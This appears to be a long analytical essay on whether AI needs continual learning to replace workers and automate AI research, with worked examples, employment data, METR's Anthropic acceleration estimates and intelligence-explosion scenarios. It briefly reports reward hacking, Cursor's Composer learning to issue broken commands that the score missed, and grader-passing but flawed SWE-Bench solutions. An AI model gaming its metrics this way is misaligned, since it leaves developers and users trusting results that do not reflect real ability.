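If the AI never improves, the human editor leads from month 3. If model upgrades add 5 points every three months, she leads from month 4, but the AI reaches her level at month 15 without learning anything on the job. In that second case, an employer who looked only at month 6 would conclude that the AI's inability to learn on the job was decisive, though by month 15 it would look like a temporary disadvantage.

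The last column assumes that 15% of the work depends on firm-specific knowledge that the AI never gains, such as which guests are friends of the host. Better models then stop helping at 85%. Patel's claim holds only if jobs resemble this column, with a large enough share of the work depending on knowledge that neither training nor notes can supply.

An AI that learns nothing may also be a reasonable substitute in jobs where people seldom stay long. The human editor starts slowly, and her total of usable clips doesn't catch up with that of the AI that never improves until the end of her sixth month. If she leaves before then, the podcast would have got more usable clips from the AI.

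An AI also doesn't have to do a whole job on its own to reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an editor takes 30 minutes to cut a clip and 10 minutes to check one that the AI has cut. A hundred clips take her 50 hours by hand. If the AI cuts 85% of them well enough, she checks all hundred and recuts 15, which takes about 24 hours. A company with ten editors might then need only five, unless cheaper clips lead it to publish more. Raising the AI's success rate to 95% saves only another five hours, because she still has to check every clip. If the company could trust the AI enough to stop checking, it would save the almost 17 hours that checking takes.

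### What has happened to employment

Payroll data show little overall effect of AI on employment so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The two groups have differed only modestly since ChatGPT appeared, though the gap is noticeable among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the sample. Employment trends also correlate with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to assist people.

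The pattern among young workers fits Patel's claim, because if AI can replace general knowledge but not experience, the least experienced workers should suffer first. It also fits two of the rival explanations, because employers give beginners easier tasks, which a less capable model can do, and a cautious firm can stop hiring long before it is ready to dismiss anyone.

Clients often hire a freelancer they don't know for a project with a clear brief. Patel's argument implies that AI should take over this work earlier than similar work done by employees. The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026) describes 2026 as a reckoning for Fiverr and Upwork, two platforms that sell well-defined projects such as copywriting and graphic design.

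Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports their finding that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Experience seems to count for a little less with clients when AI can do part of the work. But this is experience in a trade, and few freelancers have the long familiarity with one company that Patel has in mind.

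OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting rather than simply disappearing, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Patel's video editor

In November 2026 Patel answered a reader who used AI every day at work and saw no sign of the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that AIs were "currently worse than humans at almost everything", that poor learning hurt their productivity, and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

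The Remote Labor Index suggests GPT-6 might fail for reasons other than an inability to learn. One project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to fit a recorded voiceover. It required no history with the client, but the Center for AI Safety still judged Fable 5's version unacceptable as finished work. Fable 5 is an older model, and animation differs from editing interviews. Still, if GPT-6 has similar trouble with timing and images, its work for Patel would be inadequate from the first day.

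He could test this by giving GPT-6 the show's archive, edit history and audience figures, then having it and a new human editor each edit the same episode. Both would then work for six months with the same feedback. If GPT-6 did better on the first episode but worse on the last, the difference in learning would be the likely explanation. If it did worse on the first, he would need another explanation. Nobody has published such a comparison.

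He had already rated upgraded models higher at choosing clips, even though they hadn't learned on the job. His other test case, the 2028 taxes, mainly tests computer use.

### Patterns that would settle the question

Each explanation predicts a different order in which AI should take over jobs, and a different change that should speed it up:

| Main obstacle | Where AI should replace people first | What should speed it up |
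|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Self-contained contracts, and jobs that people master within weeks | Better learning, even if first-day ability stays the same |
| Reliability | Jobs made up of short, separate tasks | Fewer errors per step |
| Computer use | Jobs done mainly in text or code | Better control of ordinary software |
| General ability | Jobs with easier problems, however much local knowledge they need | More capable models |
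| Slow adoption | New firms, well before old firms in the same business | Time and reorganisation |

The fairest comparison is between jobs that need similar skills but different amounts of local knowledge. Freelance and in-house illustrators, for example, may use the same software and face equally hard briefs. If AI replaced most of the freelancers while the in-house illustrators kept their jobs for years, through several generations of better models, that would be good evidence for Patel's view. The evidence would be stronger still if companies started replacing the in-house illustrators soon after the release of a product that learned much better but was no more capable on its first day.

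The claim would be wrong if AI with fixed weights and ordinary notes took over both kinds of job at about the same time. It would also be doubtful if AI matched professionals on almost every one-shot task but still couldn't do jobs that a person learns in a week. Those jobs require little learning, so something else would have to be holding back their automation.

The current evidence fits a combination of the table's first few rows better than any single row. Freelance projects are under pressure, as Patel's argument predicts, but agents still fail most of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, where learning about a client should hardly matter. For that work, agents still need better first-day ability more urgently than continual learning. The lack of continual learning may become the main obstacle in longer jobs once agents can reliably do a good first day's work, which they can't yet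 do at Epoch.

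## Whether AI research can be automated without continual learning

Some of the work that Epoch AI tried to hand over was research, including the pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra wrongly treated the effects of its own token limit as a finding. A junior researcher who made this mistake would probably check the limit before every later experiment. If AI research depends on many such lessons, it may need continual learning as much as podcast editing does.

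Suppose a researcher at an AI company is looking for cheaper ways to train language models. She can't afford to test every idea on a full-sized model, so she starts with small ones. Changing the order of the training data gives a good result, but she has seen several such gains disappear in larger models, so she pays for a medium-sized test before she tells anyone. An AI agent could run both tests, but without her experience it might not think to run the second.

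### Why experience seems necessary

Researchers get better at such decisions over years. The AI researcher Neel Nanda advises beginners to learn more from each experiment than whether it succeeded. An agent can follow part of this advice by writing down a prediction, comparing it with the result and keeping a log. It is much harder to get an agent to pick out the one lesson that matters and then act on it without looking it up.

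AI agents have had plenty of experience, since copies of one model can run more experiments in a week than a human researcher runs in a career. Yet they are still worse than capable people at carrying out a whole project, from choosing the question to interpreting the result. The obvious explanation is that most of what each copy learns is lost when its session ends.

This is probably part of the explanation, but a model can also be too confused to benefit from its memory. The agents that Qin and colleagues tested on machine-learning problems had access to their earlier experience, but it mostly helped them get started.

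In September, Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason why the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge described a future in which AI excels at everything people turn into a benchmark but doesn't generalise to real work, and continual learning proves too hard to solve. Millidge considered this unlikely. Schulman said that models' weakest points, such as judgement and checking their own work, slow down research and engineering. He said that a model may write far more code than a person, but that doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

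Patel had made a stronger claim in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic learning abilities would find the algorithm for AGI, which people had sought for the better part of a century. Some people had told him that companies only had to train a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of this "automated Ilya" (Sutskever) could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel compared this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He added that the companies didn't seem to believe it either, since they were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, which wouldn't be necessary to automate Sutskever.

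The point about PowerPoint is weak. A company that expected to automate research within three years would still want customers in the meantime, if only to pay for the chips. The point about children is better, but designers can build a system with abilities they lack. The engineers behind the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play chess nearly as well as it did. Patel's argument works only if the search for a better learning method itself requires the kind of learning that models lack. People who disagree with him think research doesn't require that kind of learning, or that human researchers can supply it.

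### Results that a program can check

A good deal of AI research has a verifiable proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for progress. The best known is a model's loss on held-out text, which is text that it didn't see in training:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, its loss is 2 bits per token. If a new training recipe raises the probability to 0.27, the loss falls to about 1.89 bits. An agent could try a thousand changes to the recipe and keep the ones that lower the loss, without remembering anything about the others.

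This search can turn up false improvements. Suppose that none of the thousand changes does anything, but that chance differences between training runs typically move the loss by 0.01. The best of the thousand will still appear to lower the loss by about 0.03. An experienced researcher would distrust that result, but the harness can also be set up to repeat the ten best runs from new random weights, and it could require a medium-sized test as well. Once somebody knows a lesson of this kind, they can build it into the procedure, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

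The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining the metric an AI is supposed to improve. She argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into something a program can score, without leaving a way to cheat, and that this takes carefully built data and practice environments. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to issue broken commands when its developers left examples of them out of the score.

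Patel replied on November 24 that there are many hard measures of general progress. Held-out loss is the basis of pretraining, and other measures don't depend on how a system works. They include:

- how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve
- how soon a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity

The video-game measure comes close to testing the ability that Patel thinks is missing. If it works, agents could improve learning itself by trying thousands of designs and keeping those that learn new games fastest. But developers would need a steady supply of games that really are new, or the search might favour designs that suit the usual kinds of game. Most attempts at the relativity test would fail, so an agent would learn very little about which of two bad designs is better. Later text could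 also leak into the training data, as it did with the pre-1931 model talkie.

Patel also argued that a learning algorithm doesn't need a perfect metric, because good algorithms turn out to be useful on tasks other than the ones they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it proved good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. This is a good reply to the idea that every ability needs its own metric, but it is less convincing for learning on the job, because mastering games in an hour doesn't show whether a design will still be improving after six months.

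Wu's other point was about data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, using between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so Patel saw no reason why an automated researcher couldn't.

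That answers Wu's argument for pretraining, but the study didn't cover the practice environments and answers from specialists that companies also pay for. An automated researcher might generate some of this material, but it would still need a way to check whether, for example, a simulated claims department resembles a real one.

### The analogy with mathematics

Patel said AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind in November 2026. He recalled that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe fluid flow.

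Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026) gives details of that result. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents, which used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Patel estimated that a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to think that much. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that a model does better when it thinks for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so the company runs many agents at once. Brown said that this is less efficient than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context. There is little good science yet on how such large groups of agents perform.

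The agents needed to build on earlier work for at most 88 hours. They averaged 13 million tokens each, many times what Claude Code's largest context window holds, so they probably had to pass results along in some compressed form. But they didn't need to retain what they learned after the project ended.

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that although AI was starting to automate proof, there was very little evidence that it could "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepted that progress had favoured the parts of mathematics that are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. But he argued from Ord's remark that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so an ability that had looked essential turned out not to be.

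The same reply works against Patel's December argument. He had assumed that a system without a child's ability to learn couldn't make a major discovery about learning. But a system with large gaps in its abilities made a major discovery in mathematics.

Patel also thinks that good questions matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the theory it leads to, and inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, even if nobody understands why it works. Trying thousands of minor changes to a training recipe could therefore be very valuable, even though working through as many minor conjectures adds little to mathematics.

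One example comes from Sholto Douglas, who has a half-finished essay on how somebody could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer sequences. On this account, inventing the transformer mainly required combining known ideas and continuing to try, and AI is good at both.

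It is easier to see the right combination in hindsight, though. In 2015 there were also many other combinations that led nowhere, and someone had to decide which were worth the computing time. Whether persistence can replace that judgement depends on what a trial costs. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 works, while an experienced researcher chooses so well that one in 50 of hers does. The expected cost of a success is the cost of one trial divided by the chance that it works:

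| Cost of one trial | Agents trying ideas at random | Experienced researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $50 million |

The analogy between AI research and mathematics is weakest on the cost of testing ideas. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but testing an idea about large models may require a large model. As a hypothetical example, an AI company could easily do without a researcher's judgement if each trial cost $100, but would want it very much if each trial cost $1 million.

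Conceptual breakthroughs can also take up to a century to verify, as Patel discussed in an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Bernhard Riemann described his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it for general relativity in 1915. No reward signal could have shown in the first week that Riemann had chosen well. Most ideas in AI research can be evaluated much sooner, which supports Patel's argument, but a proposal for a new way of learning might look worse than existing methods for years before it looked better.

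Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepted much of this but expected a smaller result. He thought models would be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train across many chips, and that experiments would become far easier, so good ideas would matter more relative to good execution. But he didn't think the easier experiments would make models "dramatically different in nature". People still disagree about whether continual learning requires that kind of difference. A sustained search could produce better notes or sparse updates, since several groups already measure them. If continual learning needs a new way of learning, Ord's point applies more strongly.

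### Where a finding goes when the session ends

An agent that discovers a better training recipe doesn't have to remember it, because it can change the company's training code so that the next model benefits. It can also write a paper for people and later agents to read. If the company trains its next model on the agent's work, that model will also learn some of what the agent learned.

Human science also relies partly on written records. A chemist uses results from people who died before she was born, but she also learned from her supervisor and her own failed experiments, and much of that never appears in a journal. An AI company can record its agents' failures much more fully than a human laboratory can. It still has to get later agents to use those records well, and notes and long context have so far had limits in doing this.

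A reader who commented on Patel's December essay suggested that a group of AI agents could in effect learn continually even if no single agent did. If their work with customers showed that they were bad at some task, the agents could do the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work to build practice environments, train on them and update the model. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, they could still learn a new job faster than people do.

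The same reader gave one exception, which is that the group couldn't learn to win wars this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The largest training runs in AI research present a similar problem. A company can make thousands of small runs in a month, but it can afford very few at full size. It may see only a handful of cases where a change works well on small models and fails on the largest before it has to make the next decision. People also have few examples, so their advantage depends on learning a lot from each.

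Practice before release could supply some of this judgement. A developer can give a model thousands of small research problems, reward it for the final results, and hope that it becomes generally better at choosing experiments. The model would then begin each project as a better researcher, though it wouldn't improve during use. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. If so, experience in ordinary workplaces isn't essential. However, each important discovery changes the field, and a model trained on last year's problems may judge this year's poorly. It couldn't adjust until the next round of training, whereas a human researcher can begin adjusting the same day.

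### Speeding up people may be enough

The reader who commented on the December essay also questioned Patel's idea that a machine would have to discover continual learning by itself. In the scenario *AI 2027*, developers first update their models more often, and faster research then leads them to a more principled and human-like method. The reader still expected something like this, but later. AI would write nearly all the code, analyse results fairly well and suggest follow-up experiments, while the usual research process continued. If continual learning was 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace of research, it might then take only 1 to 3 years.

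At five times the pace, ten years of research would take two years. People would still provide the judgement and long-term memory. This is probably the best answer to the December argument, because it holds even if everything Patel said about the agents' learning is true.

How much AI can speed up research depends on the part it leaves to people. Engineers estimate this with Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers:

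speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* )

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If half of research time is spent coding and AI does it instantly, the whole process becomes only twice as fast. To make research five times as fast, AI has to take over at least 80% of the old working time. If our researcher spends 30% of her time choosing experiments and interpreting them, and AI helps with neither, her work can become at most about 3.3 times as fast. Time spent waiting for chips counts too, so a company with agents that work instantly may still have to wait for its training runs.

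The law assumes that the work stays the same. In practice, when experiments take less effort, people can run twenty instead of thinking carefully and running one. This again substitutes persistence for judgement, and it would allow a larger speed-up than the formula suggests. It won't help much with decisions about full-sized runs.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised the same possibility when it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in May. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but said the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By autumn, METR was measuring that acceleration inside Anthropic.

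### What the AI companies have measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes their methods. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The only payment they took from Anthropic was free use of its models.

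METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

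METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, it raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been. At that rate, ten years of work would take between five and six years. This is well short of the fivefold speed-up in the comment on Patel's essay, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

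Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a document in August saying AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

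The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt had also forecast that AI would probably automate its own research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. The METR figures fit that order of events, although they come from a company whose research still depends heavily on people. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that the pace hasn't changed, although Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it hasn't, apart from one jump.

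METR's most relevant finding for continual learning is that AI couldn't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR, however, that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon. So AI may have nearly doubled the pace while people still did the most important parts, as one would expect from the argument about speed.

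Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to over 26% in August, according to Patel. This figure doesn't measure how important the work is. Leading a quarter of the tasks could speed up research a lot or very little, depending on whether people were waiting for those tasks.

**OpenAI's research intern.** In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This definition does not require the system to improve, whereas a human intern is valuable partly because she may become a researcher.

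EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives more detailed figures from the company's November report. They are estimates of how often agents completed a research task without human help:

| Task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
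| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise in success doesn't measure ability alone. If people learned which tasks suited the agents, success would rise even if the model stayed the same. They may also have started giving the agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

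The gap between the last two rows doesn't match the usual division between checkable and uncheckable work. A program can at least partly test code for serving a model, yet agents failed at it three times out of four. Perhaps the work depends on years of decisions about OpenAI's own systems, in which case the agents lacked firm-specific knowledge. The programming may also just be difficult. The published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

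In a survey, the median researcher at the company said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide to the agents' effect on productivity.

None of these studies compared agents that kept their history with agents that didn't, so they can't show whether the agents learned from experience. At OpenAI, the models and harnesses changed between March and October, so success could double without any agent learning on the job. The evidence that METR could publish is mainly benchmark scores, and most benchmarks carry nothing over from one problem to the next. A model could therefore rise quickly on the index while retaining no more from its earlier work than its predecessor did.

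The findings are still evidence about whether automating AI research requires continual learning. If the agents inside these companies learn about as poorly as the ones the public can buy, then research at Anthropic has become much faster without human-level on-the-job learning. The assumption about the agents is reasonable, though outsiders can't confirm it while so much of the evidence is secret. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that research could continue without people, who still set the priorities at OpenAI.

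### Which parts of research need lasting learning

The parts of research seem to differ mainly in how soon anybody can tell whether the work went well, and how many chances there are to practise:

| Part of research | When the result is known | Need for lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code and monitoring runs | Minutes to days | Low, if the agent can read the code and its history |
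| Searching for changes that improve a known measure | Hours to days | Within the project only, since the code keeps the result |
| Deciding what to try next in a project | Days to weeks | Moderate, and notes may be enough |
| Judging whether a small result will hold at full size | Months, with few examples | Probably high |
| Choosing a new direction, or noticing that a measure has stopped meaning much | Often years | Probably high |

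The evidence is best for the first two rows, where agents already do a lot of work. The last two rows are judgements based on what people still do at these companies, and better training before release could change them. A model that had practised on thousands of simulated projects might spot a misleading measure on its first day, as a good new employee sometimes does. Lasting learning would then be less necessary than it looks.

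Research on continual learning itself falls into several of these rows. Agents can already search for methods that raise the gain on a benchmark or reduce forgetting, because each trial produces a score within days. A company could automate most of that search with agents that forget everything afterwards. But Patel's standard is an AI that, after six months in a job, understands it as well as a person would. A faithful test takes six months and needs a host who keeps giving feedback at a human pace. Agents could make a simulated version much faster, but somebody would still have to check whether doing well in it means doing well in the job.

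## What each answer implies for timelines

Someone could think that most jobs need human-level on-the-job learning but AI research doesn't, or the reverse. In the table, "need" means that AI can't take over the work until someone builds a system that learns this way.

| Most jobs need it | AI research needs it | Order of events | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People, with help from AI, solve continual learning. AI then takes over jobs and research at about the same time. | Perhaps a decade, with better products giving plenty of warning |
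| Yes | No | AI takes over its own research, solves continual learning, and then learns most jobs. | A few years, with little warning in the economy |
| No | Yes | AI takes over much office work while people still lead AI research. | Jobs may change within years, but AI improves at a pace that people limit |
| No | No | AI takes over both as it becomes more reliable and better at using software. | A few years for research, longer for jobs if firms are slow to adopt it |

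In December 2025 Patel answered yes to both questions. In September 2026 Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, described a similar possibility in Patel's conversation with three AI researchers. As 张 summarises O'Neill's point in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), today's methods may not be enough, and today's AI may be unable to invent the new ones, in which case progress would stall. Amodei comes closest to answering no to both.

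Few people in this debate argue that research needs continual learning and most jobs don't. That would be true if most office work were routine enough for a fixed model with good notes, while choosing a research direction took years of experience. AI would then have large effects on employment well before any intelligence explosion.

### A short timeline with little warning

If jobs need continual learning but AI research doesn't, automated researchers can work on continual learning themselves. The number of years until an AI learns as well as a person is then roughly

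*T* = *a* + (*L* − *a*)/*s*

Here *L* is how many years the problem would take at the ordinary pace of research, *a* is the number of years until AI automates research, and *s* is how many times faster research goes after that.

Suppose *L* is ten years, *a* is two and *s* is ten. People do two years of the work, and automated researchers do the other eight in about ten months, so *T* is 2.8 years. If the problem is twice as hard, so that *L* is 20, *T* rises only to 3.8 years. Showing that continual learning is difficult therefore hardly changes this forecast. The speed-up, *s*, matters much more. If it is two instead of ten, the original problem takes six years.

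The formula holds only if all the remaining work can go faster. If the agents have to try three designs in real offices, one after another, for six months each, those trials take 18 months however fast the agents think.

In the example, AI still can't hold most jobs at the end of the second year, and less than a year later it can learn them. Employment figures would show almost no sign of this beforehand. In 2025 Patel treated AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models were far from replacing workers. It may well have been, but low revenue is a poor guide to how long that will last if the missing ability comes from automated research. Part of Patel's November interview with Christiano is about why revenue growth is slowing when METR says that AI progress has doubled. Under this combination of answers, revenue growth could easily slow while AI progress doubles.

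Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that AI won't cause massive disruption outside fields like programming and mathematics in 2027 or 2028. He points out that lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI, but it doesn't seem close to transforming their work. He could be right about these professions even if an AI company automates its research in 2027.

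Patel's present position combines these two answers. He still thinks that poor learning keeps AI out of most jobs. But on November 24, he predicted that AIs with unusual skill at machine-learning research would make as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six years' worth. He expected AI to be generally capable in the way people are within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8. So the premise that made him expect slow progress in 2025 is compatible with a forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

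But in his own example, the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 didn't produce a system that could be his video editor, and another jump of the same size might not either. For his forecast to hold, automated researchers have to find a better way of learning as well as repeat the kind of progress that people have made.

### Pooling what many copies learn

People who discuss an intelligence explosion usually imagine AI writing the software for its own successor, and perhaps designing better chips too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this neglects what would be the main source of improvement once AI could learn like a person, namely experience at work. He called the alternative a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. It relies on a suggestion from Beren Millidge and would work roughly like this:

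1. A company sends out many copies of a model that can learn on the job.
2. Each copy becomes better at its own work, whether that is bookkeeping, consulting or laboratory research.
3. The copies send back what they have learned, and the company trains a central model to imitate them all, which is a form of distillation.
4. The company sends out copies of the improved model, and the cycle starts again.

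The copies could be quite specialised. Each might have what Karpathy called a "cognitive core", plus the knowledge and skills for one kind of job.

A human bookkeeper can teach a few trainees, and most of what she knows leaves with her when she retires. If 1,000 copies of an agent spend a month at 1,000 accounting firms, every copy can start the next month with some of what they all learned. The central model should learn that suppliers often bill late and that imports may need separate treatment. It shouldn't apply the bakeries' code 6200 to everyone, so a person or procedure has to separate general lessons from local ones.

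Merging also causes forgetting. According to 张, O'Neill said a model starts to lose its general abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether it learns from written examples or by distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less and so preserves old abilities better, but it adds little new knowledge. Millidge said a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point stops improving, which is why companies eventually train a new one. The researchers still expected the time between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, and thought continual learning would be solved by then.

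**Diminishing returns.** Patel expected each additional copy to contribute less. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and he doubted that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. He suggested that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. For example, the central model's mistakes might fall like this:

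mistakes(*N*) = mistakes(1) × *N*^(−0.1)

*N* is the number of copies, and the exponent of 0.1 is invented for illustration. If a model that learned from one copy makes 100 mistakes a month, a model that learned from 1,000 copies makes about 50, and one that learned from a million copies makes about 25.

The millionth copy could still help with rare events. If a certain kind of fraud turns up once in 10,000 months of work, 1,000 copies have less than a 10% chance of seeing it in a given month, while a million copies will see it about 100 times. An auditor may need that experience, though a consultant can probably do without most rare cases.

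Patel didn't expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its competitors, partly because of diminishing returns. With the exponent above, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival makes only about a fifth fewer mistakes. He also thought the first version would work only partly, and that other companies would soon see how it was done and improve on it. Earlier advantages that people expected to reinforce themselves, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition. He accepted that the sudden arrival of a complete solution could end the competition, but he didn't expect that to happen.

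A software-only intelligence explosion doesn't require customers. In a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel, Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, described it as a feedback loop with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what the AIs generate themselves. Better AIs find ways to get more from the same resources, which produces still better AIs. If this continues long enough, it could yield something like ten years of progress in six months.

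That would be 20 times the ordinary pace, whereas METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice the ordinary one. Whether a doubled pace leads to a twentyfold one depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining research gets harder. Suppose the next year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth takes 10% less time than the last, ten years' worth takes a little over three years. If each takes 10% longer, ten years' worth takes about eight. Both paths look nearly the same for the first year, which is one reason people can interpret METR's evidence so differently.

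An explosion driven by pooled learning would be visible from outside, because customers would have to give AI real work, and workers, managers and tax offices would notice. It also can't get far until the copies of the AI learn well. A software-only explosion could happen almost entirely inside a few companies, starting with agents that forget each project when it ends. It could then lead to the pooled-learning kind if automated researchers built an AI that learns well and companies deployed it.

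### Whether an AI can become generally capable inside a data centre

How much warning people get also depends on whether a software-only explosion can produce general ability, or only better AI researchers. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly make it superhuman at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would keep raising its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

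Reed's reason is that skill comes from practice, and for most work an AI company has nothing for its models to practise on. Programming is unusual because the internet holds so much actual code. For most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public record of how founders negotiate a round of investment. A model that has read a lot of advice about the card game Dominion can write more of it, but reading advice doesn't teach the model to win.

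Better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, according to Reed, because a learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing coding models to their current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and thinks most occupations now lack comparable data.

An AI company could try to simulate the missing experience, but Reed expects two problems. First, the AI would have trouble knowing whether its simulation was accurate. Even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-Bench benchmark. Second, some facts don't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet.

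Other people have reached similar conclusions from robotics and reinforcement learning. Lee bases his forecast about the professions on the sim-to-real gap in robotics. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulator, with years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments. The same approach works less well for many other tasks. Sutton's point that the world is too big to put into a system in advance applies to simulators too, and Sequoia Capital reports that he and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

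Christiano disagrees, because he thinks an AI trained only in a data centre could still outmatch people. One part of his November interview with Patel is titled "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". If that is right, the AI doesn't need to know every job before it is deployed, because it can learn the rest afterwards.

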